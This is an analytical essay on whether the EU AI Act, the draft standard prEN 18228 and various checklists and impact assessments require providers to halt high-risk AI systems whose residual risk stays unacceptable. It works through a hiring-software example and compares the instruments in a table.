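The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, could stop providers from choosing convenient limits. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing it at the European Commission's request. Their draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9(5) leaves open who judges whether the residual risks are acceptable, and the draft's introduction makes the provider responsible for this.

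A provider following the draft therefore could not accept a risk based on an unwritten feeling. The draft makes management responsible for the policy for setting the criteria. It has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on the evidence behind them. This should make it harder to change a limit without anyone noticing. But the draft sets no numerical limit for the hiring tool, so a provider with a documented reason for four points might still satisfy it.

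A note in the draft treats an acceptable overall residual risk as part of conformity with the standard. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes the corresponding step of the process as a duty to reduce unacceptable risks before the product goes on the market. That description fits a risk that can still be reduced, but it is less helpful to a provider whose last measure has failed.

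The standard is also late. The draft was ready in December 2025 and went to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, dates the start of the enquiry to 7 May 2026 and publication to 30 March 2027. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German consultation closed on 11 November 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on AI standards that do well in the enquiry and to leave any comments for the next version. Someone who objected to the criteria for acceptable risk during the enquiry might therefore see no change in the first edition.

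After publication, the standard would still need to be referenced in the EU's Official Journal to have its legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews a finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for reference there. Providers who follow the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity only after this step. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard to complete this process covers quality management, and that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026. Even if the risk-management standard appears on schedule, only eight months will remain before Article 9 applies to hiring software.

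Critics also question whether standards bodies should influence this judgement at all. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that members of these bodies come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights. They quote the European Commission's 2000 statement that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility". The draft answers only part of this criticism, because it describes consultation with affected people as useful when defining criteria but doesn't require their agreement. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

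### Whether violations of rights add up

A provider that wants a single figure for overall residual risk has to add up different harms. The usual method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and adds the results:

expected risk = P(E₁) × s(E₁) + P(E₂) × s(E₂) + …

Multiplying probability by severity works tolerably for comparing similar physical injuries. If one machine design causes ten broken fingers a year and another causes six, the second is better in that respect. But the formula has what Gasiola and colleagues call a blind spot. It gives a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster with a severity of 10,000 the same score as a nuisance that is certain to happen and has a severity of 1, although few people would treat them alike.

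Fundamental rights create a further problem because they have no common unit of measurement. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not quantify the effects on them, at least in money. Many of the harms are also invisible. The draft standard's definition of harm, which iTeh Standards reproduces, includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no material or immaterial loss. Covert surveillance, for example, can interfere with people's privacy without their knowing.

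Those who think rights can be measured point out that courts already do something similar. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Courts also have to assess how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate. But compensating a victim afterwards does not entitle anyone to plan further violations at the same price. If it did, a company could make 1,000 unlawful transfers acceptable by budgeting €400 for each.

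Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking the severity of interferences with rights, for example from low to very high, instead of pricing them. Judges make such rankings whenever they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. But an assessor cannot simply add ranks together. Giving a minor privacy breach a 1 and discrimination in hiring a 3 does not mean that three such breaches are as bad as one discriminatory rejection.

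They combine the ranking with what they call a severity-first approach, which they find implicit in the Act. The assessor looks at severity before probability, so as not to dismiss a grave interference because it is unlikely. When an interference reaches the recognised core of a right, they consider the harm greater than any purpose the system serves. For other interferences, the assessor weighs the harm against the system's purpose. The draft standard makes a related distinction between absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, and qualified rights, which allow interference under legal conditions.

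Adding up harms can also hide the inequality that a right exists to prevent. Suppose the hiring tool also screens 18,000 applicants who are not disabled. After human review, it wrongly rejects 108 disabled applicants (5.4%) and 432 others (2.4%), or 540 people in all. A rival version wrongly rejects 160 disabled applicants (8%) and 270 others (1.5%), or 430 in all. If only the total mattered, the rival would be better, because it harms 110 fewer people. But it also more than doubles the gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful rejection, from 3 percentage points to 6.5. The right to non-discrimination concerns how a person fares compared with others, and a total cannot show that.

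Numbers still matter. An excess of 60 people is worse than an excess of 20, and a provider that refused to count could not tell whether a measure had worked. But offsetting a harm with a benefit is harder to justify when the benefit goes to someone else. A surgeon can reasonably accept a small risk of burning a patient because the same patient benefits from the operation. It is much harder to tell a disabled applicant that her wrongful rejection is acceptable because the tool saved the employer money or made fewer mistakes about other people.

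## Whether the EU AI Act requires a stop when no measure is enough

No article of the AI Act explicitly states what a provider must do if it has tried every measure it knows and the residual risk is still unacceptable. Schuett inferred from the 2021 proposal that the provider must stop both development and deployment, but conceded that Article 9 does not state this.

Two provisions of the enacted Act could undermine his conclusion. Article 9(3) limits the risk-management duties to risks that providers can reasonably reduce, and Article 2(8) exempts most work before release. His conclusion still holds for deployment for nearly all risks, but not for development.

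### The argument for an implied stop

The argument no longer has to rest on the logic of a loop, because the enacted articles supply the steps:

1. The provider's measures must make the residual risk acceptable (Article 9(5)).
2. In this case, no available measure does so.
3. The system therefore fails a requirement that every high-risk system must meet (Article 8).
4. The provider has to ensure that its system meets the requirements (Article 16) and must state in a signed declaration that it does (Article 47). Here it can do neither honestly.
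5. The provider therefore may not release the system.

Under the European Commission's *Article 8*, high-risk systems "shall comply" with all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 9. It is harder to show that failing a requirement bars a system's release. Article 43 only obliges the provider to put the system through a conformity assessment. A provider could get a negative result and still have complied with Article 43, so the article doesn't itself ban release.

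The ban has to come from Articles 16 and 47. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the provider must declare that the system meets the requirements, and thereby assumes responsibility for compliance. A provider that has judged the residual risk unacceptable would knowingly be signing a false statement.

Under the Act, an importer that has good grounds to think a high-risk system breaks the rules may not release it in the EU until someone has corrected the problem, and a similar rule binds distributors. The Act has no matching express ban for providers, and a sceptic could point out that the legislature could have written one. But providers already have the heavier duty of ensuring compliance, and it would be strange if a distributor had to refuse a system that its maker was free to supply.

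Article 20 weakens the argument that the Act does not require a stop. A provider with reason to consider that a system it has released does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If no correction exists, a provider that knowingly released a non-conforming system would have to start withdrawing, disabling or recalling it as soon as it was released.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, support the same conclusion. *Recital 46*, reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, states that providers should release high-risk systems only if the systems comply with the Act, so that those available in the EU "do not pose unacceptable risks to important Union public interests".

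The emergency procedure in Article 46 is better evidence because it is binding, and it still requires a system's residual risk to be acceptable even when the conformity assessment is unfinished. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, may allow a high-risk system onto its country's market before the assessment is complete. It may do so only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting people's lives, and only if it concludes that the system complies with the requirements, including Article 9. When there is an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without this permission, but if the authority later refuses it, they must stop at once and discard the results.

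Most of Article 9 describes a process, but paragraph 5 requires measures that achieve a result, and the provider in this case has no measures that do. One objection to requiring a stop is that Article 9 regulates the provider's process rather than its product. On that view, a company that identified the risk, tested for it, tried its measures and recorded an unacceptable result has arguably run an exemplary risk management system. Schuett mentions a related view, that Article 9 is mainly an organisational requirement and affects individuals only indirectly, and leaves the question open.

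Even when no measure can make the risk acceptable, a company can comply with the Act by keeping the system off the market, so the Act doesn't require anything impossible. This answers another argument lawyers might make, that the duty to find a measure lapses when none exists, under the old maxim that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible.

Article 8 requires compliance "taking into account" the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art probably determines which measures a provider has to try and how thoroughly it has to test them. A provider could argue instead that a system complies if it is as safe as current knowledge allows, whatever risk remains. This is the provider's better argument, but it would reduce Article 9(5) to a test of effort, and the judgement on residual risk would add nothing.

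For AI in regulated products, whether a stop is required may depend on other laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, allows the European Commission to limit individual requirements, including Article 9, where the law on the product protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. If it limited Article 9 for medical devices, a manufacturer might have to look for a stop rule in the device regulation, which allows benefits to be weighed against risks.

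### Risks that nobody can reduce

Article 9(3) is the most serious problem for the argument that the Act requires a stop. In the European Commission's current text, the risks in Article 9 "shall concern only those which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. Read literally, this excludes risks that nothing can reduce. A provider would have to address risks that are easy to fix but would have no duty under Article 9 to make these risks acceptable. They would not put the system in breach of the article, so the argument for a stop would fail.

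The clause comes from the Council's 2022 drafts. According to Schuett, the French Presidency proposed it and the Czech Presidency kept it. It replaced the step in which providers estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. Schuett had explained that limiting the step to those risks kept providers responsible only for risks they could control, and the new clause probably had a similar aim. He noted that the clause would narrow the risks providers answer for. But he based his conclusion about stopping on the Commission's original text and did not test it against the clause.

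The final Act restores the evaluation step as Article 9(2)(b) and makes the clause a separate paragraph. It also applies the clause more broadly. The Presidency drafts applied it to the risks in paragraph 2, but the final Act applies it to the risks "referred to in this Article", which would include the residual risk in paragraph 5. This change supports the literal reading.

Even so, that reading covers fewer cases than it seems to. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and the clause does not require the reduction to be sufficient. In the hiring example, retraining and human review cut the gap from eight percentage points to three. The provider could mitigate that risk, so it stays within Article 9 even though it is still over the limit. The clause excludes only a risk that design, development and information cannot reasonably reduce at all.

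A provider might argue that the last three points are a separate risk, which nothing can reduce. But then there would never be any residual risk to judge under Article 9(5). If another reasonable measure existed, the provider would still have to apply it, and if none existed, the article wouldn't cover the remaining risk. Courts usually avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. Article 9(5)(b) also calls for control measures against risks "that cannot be eliminated", so the legislature expected some such risks to stay in the assessment.

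Providers may be unable to reduce a few risks at all. For example, a government might buy lawful border-screening software, run it on its own computers, and use it after an election to harass a minority. A warning in the manual would not stop officials who intend the harm, and the provider may have no reasonable technical way to prevent it. The literal reading is not absurd here, since the officials are to blame and the legislature may not have wanted to hold the provider responsible for their actions.

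On a purposive reading of the Act, a provider should not release a system with a danger it cannot control. Recital 46 supports this reading. So does Schuett's account of Article 9 as a backup for the risks that are expected to remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 9 would serve that purpose poorly if it ignored the risks that are hardest to reduce. Article 9(5) also covers the system's "overall residual risk", which an assessor can hardly judge while leaving out its worst hazard.

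None of these points is decisive when a risk cannot be reduced at all. A recital cannot override an article, and Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's purposes, alongside a high level of protection. Paragraph 3 also limits the risks covered by the article in which the phrase "overall residual risk" appears. A court could reasonably find for the provider of the border software, though the authorities have separate powers over systems that present a risk.

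The word "reasonably" could let a provider exclude a risk from Article 9 by claiming that only an unreasonably expensive measure would have any effect on it. Cost would then determine whether the provider has to assess the risk at all, as well as how much it has to spend on it. But removing a dangerous function is a design change that eliminates the risk, so design can eliminate nearly every risk. If the function is the whole product, deciding whether its removal is reasonable means deciding whether the company has to stop, which the clause does not settle.

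Commentators on the final text hold that a provider should not deploy a system whose risk stays unacceptable despite state-of-the-art measures, or that the provider must reduce the risk further or discontinue the system. They tend to state this briefly, as a consequence of Article 9(5). Their conclusion is sound for any risk the provider can partly reduce, which covers most cases engineers will meet.

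### Whether development must stop too

Schuett's conclusion covered development as well as deployment. The exemption for research, testing and development in Article 2(8) makes that hard to defend, and so does the enacted definition of a provider. The proposal Schuett analysed defined a provider as someone who develops a system, or has it developed, "with a view to placing it on the market". The enacted definition, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires that the person actually releases the system. A company that abandons a system before release therefore never becomes its provider, so the duties in Article 16, which bind only providers, do not apply to it.

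Article 9 nevertheless describes risk management as a process for the system's "entire lifecycle" and requires testing at any suitable time during development. The simplest way to reconcile this with the exemption is to treat the duties during development as conditions of release. A company that wants to sell hiring software in 2028 has to manage the software's risks from the design stage. If the company never releases the software, it has no duties under Article 9. But the exemption does not cover testing the software on real job applicants or letting the company's own recruiters start using it.

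The Act does expressly provide for halting work before release in one setting, the regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises companies as they develop and test AI. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires adequate mitigation of significant risks. The authority may suspend the testing or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, "if no effective mitigation is possible".

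The recital behind this rule goes further. In the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a failure to mitigate should result in "the suspension of the development and testing process". That supports Schuett's use of "development", but only for sandboxes, and recitals are not binding. The article itself allows authorities to suspend testing or participation in the sandbox but does not require them to, and it does not mention development. A company removed from a sandbox could probably continue development in its own laboratory under the general exemption.

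The sandbox rule lets an authority halt a supervised trial when nothing can reduce the risk. A sceptic could argue that the Act implies no requirement to stop elsewhere, because the legislature considered failed mitigation and wrote a rule for it only there. This inference is weak because it would leave the company free to sell the same system to the public after the authority had halted its trial.

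In 2026, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, but again did not restrict development. For providers, the ban covers only release, and the recitals to the amendment state that it should not prevent them from developing the technical capability to generate images. If developers of image generators may keep working on systems that they could not lawfully release, the Act can hardly require developers of hiring software to stop work because its residual risk is unacceptable.

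The exemption also makes practical sense because new measures come out of development. If the hiring company had to close its project when its last idea failed, it would never find the training method that closes the gap. The exemption suits hiring software, which harms nobody until someone uses it on applicants, but it is less suited to a system that could do damage during development, for instance if someone stole it. Article 2(8) refers developers only to other EU law for that danger.

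### Lawful ways round a stop

A provider barred from releasing a system can often release a similar one, or release the same one elsewhere. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what happens to the dangerous function. For example, tests might show that software for ranking emergency calls by urgency, another use listed in Annex III, works well for adults but often places seriously ill children too low in the queue, and that no measure corrects this.

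The provider could narrow the intended purpose to calls about adults. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a new manual and brochure can change it. The restriction removes the risk if call handlers can tell in time that a call concerns a child and the software then does not rank it. If the restriction appears only in the manual, tired handlers will overlook it. Ranking children's calls is then reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the provider still has to evaluate. Article 9(9) also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

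A provider could go further and sell the software as a general tool for ranking text, excluding emergency calls altogether. If a call centre then used it for emergency calls, Article 25 would make the call centre the provider, because it had changed the system's intended purpose and so made it high-risk. The original company would normally have to cooperate and share its documentation, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn the tool into a high-risk system. Responsibility would then move to an organisation that knows far less about the software. Callers would be no safer unless the call centre discovered the software's problem with children and stopped using it.

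Relabelling is harder for AI in regulated products. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider chooses, and components that serve only convenience or efficiency generally do not count as safety components. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, whatever its purpose. A manufacturer could not avoid this classification by describing an AI controller for lift doors as a time-saving feature if a fault could crush a passenger.

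Another route is to claim that a listed system is not high-risk at all. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. One of four conditions must hold:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review;
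- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes automatically evaluating how well someone is likely to perform at work, so software that scores job applicants does not qualify for the exemption.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, without needing anyone's approval. They must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database before release, and show the documentation to an authority on request.

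A provider that has found an unacceptable residual risk can hardly claim that the same system poses no significant risk. It can honestly claim the exemption only after changing the system. If the emergency software stopped ranking calls and only flagged duplicate reports of the same accident, the dangerous function would be gone. If it instead summarized each call for a human who did the ranking, the provider might describe this as a preparatory task. But if a summary failed to mention that the patient was a baby, the child could wait just as long as before, and if the exemption applied, the provider would not have to assess that risk under Article 9.

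Providers may also try to use the instructions to pass the risk to deployers. This reduces the risk if deployers can do something that the provider cannot, such as having a second person check every call about a child. The provider must then judge realistically whether call centres have the staff for this, because the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A warning alone achieves much less, because telling a call centre that the software underestimates how ill children are does not get an ambulance to them any sooner. The instructions must in any case describe known circumstances that may lead to risks and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

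The drafting history also suggests that telling users about a risk was never meant to substitute for making it acceptable. A sentence in the 2021 proposal required providers to inform users about residual risks, but Schuett's account shows that it concerned risks the providers had already judged acceptable. Both Council Presidencies wanted to delete the sentence, and the enacted Article 9 does not contain it.

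A warning in the manual about a serious danger may give every customer a reason to stop using the system, which the provider hoped to avoid. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, in the sense that triggers the authorities' powers, even when its staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority.

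The provider could also sell the system only outside the EU. The Act applies to companies that release systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so it does not prevent a French company from doing this with its emergency software. Selling elsewhere usually moves the risk to children in other countries. It removes the risk only if the cause was specific to Europe, for example if the software misheard children speaking a language that nobody speaks in the new market.

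The Act also covers providers and deployers based outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. A call centre in Tunisia that used an AI system to rank emergency calls from France would therefore fall under the Act. This rule covers only companies in third countries, so it is less clear whether it applies to a French company that supplies the system to the call centre.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems, so a provider cannot avoid the Act by releasing such a system under an open-source licence. The Act would not apply if the provider supplied the system exclusively for military purposes, but soldiers and civilians could then face the danger that made it unacceptable elsewhere.

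For the next year, the easiest way to avoid a stop is to release early. If the company sells its emergency software to private call centres before the high-risk rules apply and then leaves the design largely unchanged, the exemption for older systems lets it continue, even though the risk to children has not fallen. For software intended for public authorities, which run many emergency call centres, an early release only postpones the duty to comply until 2030.

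## What checklists and impact assessments say about stopping

A project team is more likely to encounter the question of residual risk in a checklist, a bank of questions or an impact assessment than in the text of Article 9. These forms take the team through a system's risks one item at a time. If no measure makes the hiring software's risk acceptable, whoever fills in the form needs to know which answer ends the project and who has the power to end it. The applicants also have an interest in whether anyone outside the company will read that answer.

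### Checklists that assume every risk can be addressed

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for the internal conformity assessments that most providers of high-risk systems will have to carry out. It is based on the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The research repository SSRN has recorded about 24,000 downloads of the paper, which shows wide interest but not how many companies have used the procedure on a real system.

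The core of *capAI* is an internal review protocol of 40 items covering five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Each item is a statement that a particular person, such as the project manager or a data scientist, must confirm, usually with supporting evidence. In items 12 and 16, the project manager confirms that the team has "considered and addressed" the risks it found in the data and in the model.

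The manager of the hiring project could truthfully confirm item 16, because the evidence required is a list of countermeasures and the team has two, retraining and human review. The item does not require the team to state how much risk remains after those measures. Two later items, on the system's main failures and on the risks of deployment, require a description of how to "resolve or account for" the problem, and a team can account for a risk just by writing it down.

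The items on performance are harder to confirm. The team sets criteria at the design stage, and the model has to meet them in training, in tests and in live use. If those criteria include the one-point limit on the gap between disabled and other applicants, the software fails, and the manager cannot honestly confirm the item. The protocol includes no next step for the manager and no item for a risk that the team could not address, and it does not assign anyone to decide whether to abandon the system.

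As with Article 9, the checklist arguably implies a requirement to stop, because a provider that cannot confirm every item cannot honestly declare that the system conforms. This is a fair reading of a procedure meant to demonstrate conformity. But people use checklists so that they don't have to work out the implications themselves, and this one leaves out the requirement to stop, which is its most consequential implication.

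The retirement stage does not help an organisation decide when to stop a system, because it begins after that decision. Its two items help the organisation manage the risks of taking the system out of service, such as what happens to stored data and connected systems.

The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) also gives a team little help in deciding when to abandon a system. An expert group set up by the European Commission published it in 2020 as a self-assessment based on the group's own 2019 ethics guidelines. Its most relevant question is whether the organisation has a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. That concerns interrupting a running system, such as a robot arm, rather than abandoning a product. The guidelines are clearer, advising against going ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. An organisation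 that used only the list could miss that advice.

In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) merged ALTAI with four other frameworks, from NIST, Microsoft, the Canadian government and the Australian state of New South Wales. They extracted 382 questions, combined those that overlapped, and revised the result after trying it on eight AI projects. The current version has 245 questions, some of them based on the AI Act. Most are yes-or-no questions, and the answers to detailed questions together give a rough measure for the broader question above them.

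An executive can use such a measure to see where the risks are concentrated, but someone still has to choose the score at which to stop a project. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality", and they recommend requiring evidence for each answer. That evidence would expose a false yes, but the organisation would still have to decide what to do when the answer is correctly no.

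### NIST's instruction to cease

One of the Question Bank's five sources does contain an explicit stop. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of that guide, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable levels of risk. The chapter gives three examples:

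- significant negative impacts are imminent;
- severe harms are actually occurring;
- catastrophic risks are present.

NIST's instruction covers development as well as deployment, so it probably goes further than the AI Act. It is also temporary, since work can resume once the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. However, new measures usually come out of development, so stopping all development could make them harder to find. The sensible reading is that engineers may keep working on the risk itself while they stop building the rest of the system, though NIST does not say so explicitly.

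The words "in a safe manner" matter most for systems that people already depend on. If a call centre suddenly switched off its software for ranking emergency calls, handlers who had never ranked calls by hand might make worse mistakes than the software did. capAI's retirement items would help in this case because they require someone to assess the risks of switching a system off.

NIST's rule is weak because the organisation may get to set the threshold for stopping. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. If no law or industry guideline sets one, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself. The hiring company would have to stop under its one-point limit but could carry on if it raised the limit to four. The three examples constrain it a little, because a company that knows severe harm is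 occurring would struggle to call that acceptable. But it is debatable whether 60 extra wrongful rejections a year count as severe, and the company itself would decide. NIST is also revising the framework, so the passage may change.

### The Council of Europe's lost STOP

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, considered a much blunter tool, a questionnaire that generates a report from the team's answers. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, for the Council's committee on AI.

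Question 3 is whether the team has checked the law and found a legal basis for the system. If the team answers "no", the form prints STOP and an instruction not to proceed. If the team answers "unsure", the form also prints STOP, which applies until the team has found out. Question 7 is whether the system is on the EU's list of prohibited systems. If the team answers "yes", the form shows a warning that the risk is too high to proceed and that nobody should develop or implement such a system in that form.

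Users who get either message can still continue with the questionnaire. This is reasonable, since answering more questions harms nobody, but it also shows that the form cannot stop the project.

Both questions test whether the system is lawful, so the hiring software would pass them. The proposal comes closer to residual risk in its definition of a "prohibitive risk factor". This calls for pre-emptive measures when the severity, scale and irreversibility of a potential harm outweigh what mitigation can achieve. The questionnaire also calculates a risk index for each harm:

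risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity and likelihood are each scored from 1 to 4, and the number of people affected adds between 0.5 and 2. In a sample report on a hiring tool, Leslie and colleagues give discrimination a gravity of 3. The tool screens 20,000 people a year, which adds 1, and is very likely to disadvantage disabled applicants, which adds 4. The total is 8, the threshold for "very high" risk. Retraining and human review would not change the total, because discrimination remains very likely at a gap of three points.

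For a score of 8 or more, the report recommends asking experts and stakeholders whether the team can make the risk tolerable "or whether this is not feasible, and the risks are unacceptable". Few instruments state the question so plainly, but the recommendation includes no instruction for a team that concludes the risks are unacceptable.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* criticizes the arithmetic. It argues that assessors need to justify how they combine variables and avoid giving any of them too much weight, and it notes that this index, as the 2024 paper describes it, adds severity to likelihood.

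An unlikely death in a small group scores 5.5, or "moderate", while a minor harm that is very likely to reach more than a million people scores 7, or "high". Leslie and colleagues defend adding the scores on the grounds that each step on their scales is roughly a multiple of the step below, so addition resembles multiplying the underlying quantities. They also intend the index only to decide how thorough the later assessment should be. Even so, a team that sees a possible death rated "moderate" may never ask whether it should stop.

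The version that governments adopted has no STOP in its methodology. Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the methodology and the first supporting materials. Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the materials a year later. HUDERIA is an impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users make an "initial determination" of whether anyone should develop or deploy the system. They weigh its benefits against its risks and consider whether its use is incompatible with any of these principles. If they decide against the system, the assessment ends there.

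A set of "zero questions" helps a team weigh whether to stop. They include whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the team has the resources to mitigate the risks adequately. The team can return to these questions after drawing up its mitigation plan, which is the right time to ask them if the last measure has failed.

This improves on the Turing proposal in one respect, because the zero questions could lead a team to reject a lawful system, such as hiring software that treats disabled applicants worse than the recruiters it replaces. But no answer has a fixed consequence, and the team may weigh the employer's savings against the applicants' losses. The methodology also ranks four responses to harm: avoid it, mitigate it, restore people to their earlier situation, or compensate them. Compensation is for cases where the others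 are "neither possible nor effective". A team that has run out of measures would therefore find advice in the mitigation plan on compensating victims, but no instruction to abandon the system.

HUDERIA is not binding, and organisations can choose which parts to use. Even states that join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI do not have to use it. The STOP may have disappeared partly because the Council of Europe includes countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey, where a list of systems prohibited in the EU has no legal force.

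### Rules for public bodies

Some governments have gone further with their own departments. Under the Australian Capital Territory government's *ACT AI Assurance Framework*, a team completes a self-assessment, decides whether its project should continue as it is, continue with additional treatments, or stop, and submits the assessment to an advisory group. Listing "stop" as an ordinary outcome is a small change, but it could matter a great deal because it lets a manager choose to stop a project while following the normal process.

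In Western Australia, a project goes to an outside advisory board if its residual risk is mid-range or higher after mitigation, if it costs more than five million Australian dollars, or if it receives money from a particular government fund. According to the WA Government, the board's advice is non-binding and the department can proceed with the project during the review. A department could therefore put a system into use before the board advises against it.

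NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022) told agencies to complete its assessment before using a system and to pilot every system before expanding it. The assessment could take more than 40 hours, and agencies rated their own risk. According to NSW Government's *AI for public servants*, the new version uses built-in scoring to turn the answers into a risk level because the government wanted a less subjective method. Officials can no longer choose the risk level directly, but they still supply the answers that determine it.

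If risk remains high after a New South Wales agency has applied every control, the agency can escalate the case to the state's AI Review Committee, according to Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* describes the referral as mandatory for systems rated high or critical, which agencies must also enter in a register. Referral gives someone outside the project a chance to object, which neither capAI nor NIST guarantees. Agencies must repeat the assessment whenever a system's features, data or purpose change.

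In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. An agency must stop any use that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, for instance because a safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum's 2024 predecessor already required agencies to stop using AI if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough. capAI has no such rule. Under the 2024 memorandum, though, the agency itself still judged what level of risk was acceptable.

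### Prior consultation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, falls between a voluntary checklist and a ban. It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any use that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants will normally need one. This duty already applies, unlike Article 9 of the AI Act.

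If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The article's wording is awkward because a high risk "in the absence of measures" by the controller could describe almost any risky project before mitigation. European data protection authorities interpret it as applying when the risk remains high because the controller cannot find sufficient measures.

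The authority has eight weeks to respond and can take six more if the case is complex. If it believes the planned processing would break the GDPR, for example because the controller has not reduced the risk enough, it gives written advice. It can also use its other powers, which include forbidding the processing.

Once the employer in the hiring example has recorded that disabled applicants face a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must therefore consult an authority with the power to refuse. None of the checklists requires this. But the duty depends on the employer's own rating of the risk. An employer that rates the risk "medium" avoids both the consultation and a wait of up to 14 weeks, and the authority may never learn about the case.

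Figures on how often controllers consult are scarce, and there seems to be no regular EU-wide count. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that controllers usually manage to reduce their risks or that they rarely admit when they fail.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act is weaker on this point. From December 2027, public bodies and some private deployers will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights and notify an authority of the results. The article does not require them to wait for the authority to reply, and it does not cover most private employers.

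### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What triggers a stop | Who decides | What follows from a bad answer | Who outside sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *capAI* | Nothing explicit | The provider's staff | An item stays unconfirmed | Nobody routinely; the provider may have to disclose it in a legal dispute |
| ALTAI | Nothing explicit for a failed project | The organisation | The organisation chooses | Nobody, unless the organisation publishes it |
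| Question Bank (Lee and colleagues) | No threshold built into the yes/no format | The organisation | A worse score on the broader question | Nobody, unless the organisation shares it |
| NIST framework | Unacceptable risk, with three examples | The organisation | Development and deployment should cease until the risk is manageable | Nobody has to |
| Turing proposal (Leslie and colleagues) | No legal basis, or a prohibited system | The project team | A message not to proceed | Stakeholders who take part |
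| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Risks outweigh benefits, or the use is incompatible with human rights | The authorities or the project team | Possibly a decision not to develop or deploy | Stakeholders, and the public where appropriate |
| Australian Capital Territory | The team's own judgement | The project team | Extra treatments or a stop | An advisory group; possibly the public on request |
| Western Australia | None; mid-range residual risk triggers a review | The department | Non-binding advice | An advisory board |
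| New South Wales | High residual risk triggers a referral | The agency, after outside review | Registration and independent review | The AI Review Committee |
| US federal memorandum | Failure to apply minimum safeguards | The agency | Discontinuation or a waiver | The White House budget office |
| GDPR, Article 36 | High residual risk triggers consultation | The controller, then the authority | Advice or a ban | The data protection authority |

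In most rows, the organisation that wants the system also answers the question that could lead to it being stopped. How useful these instruments are therefore depends heavily on how honestly organisations assess themselves.

### New York's hiring audits

The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has prohibited employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

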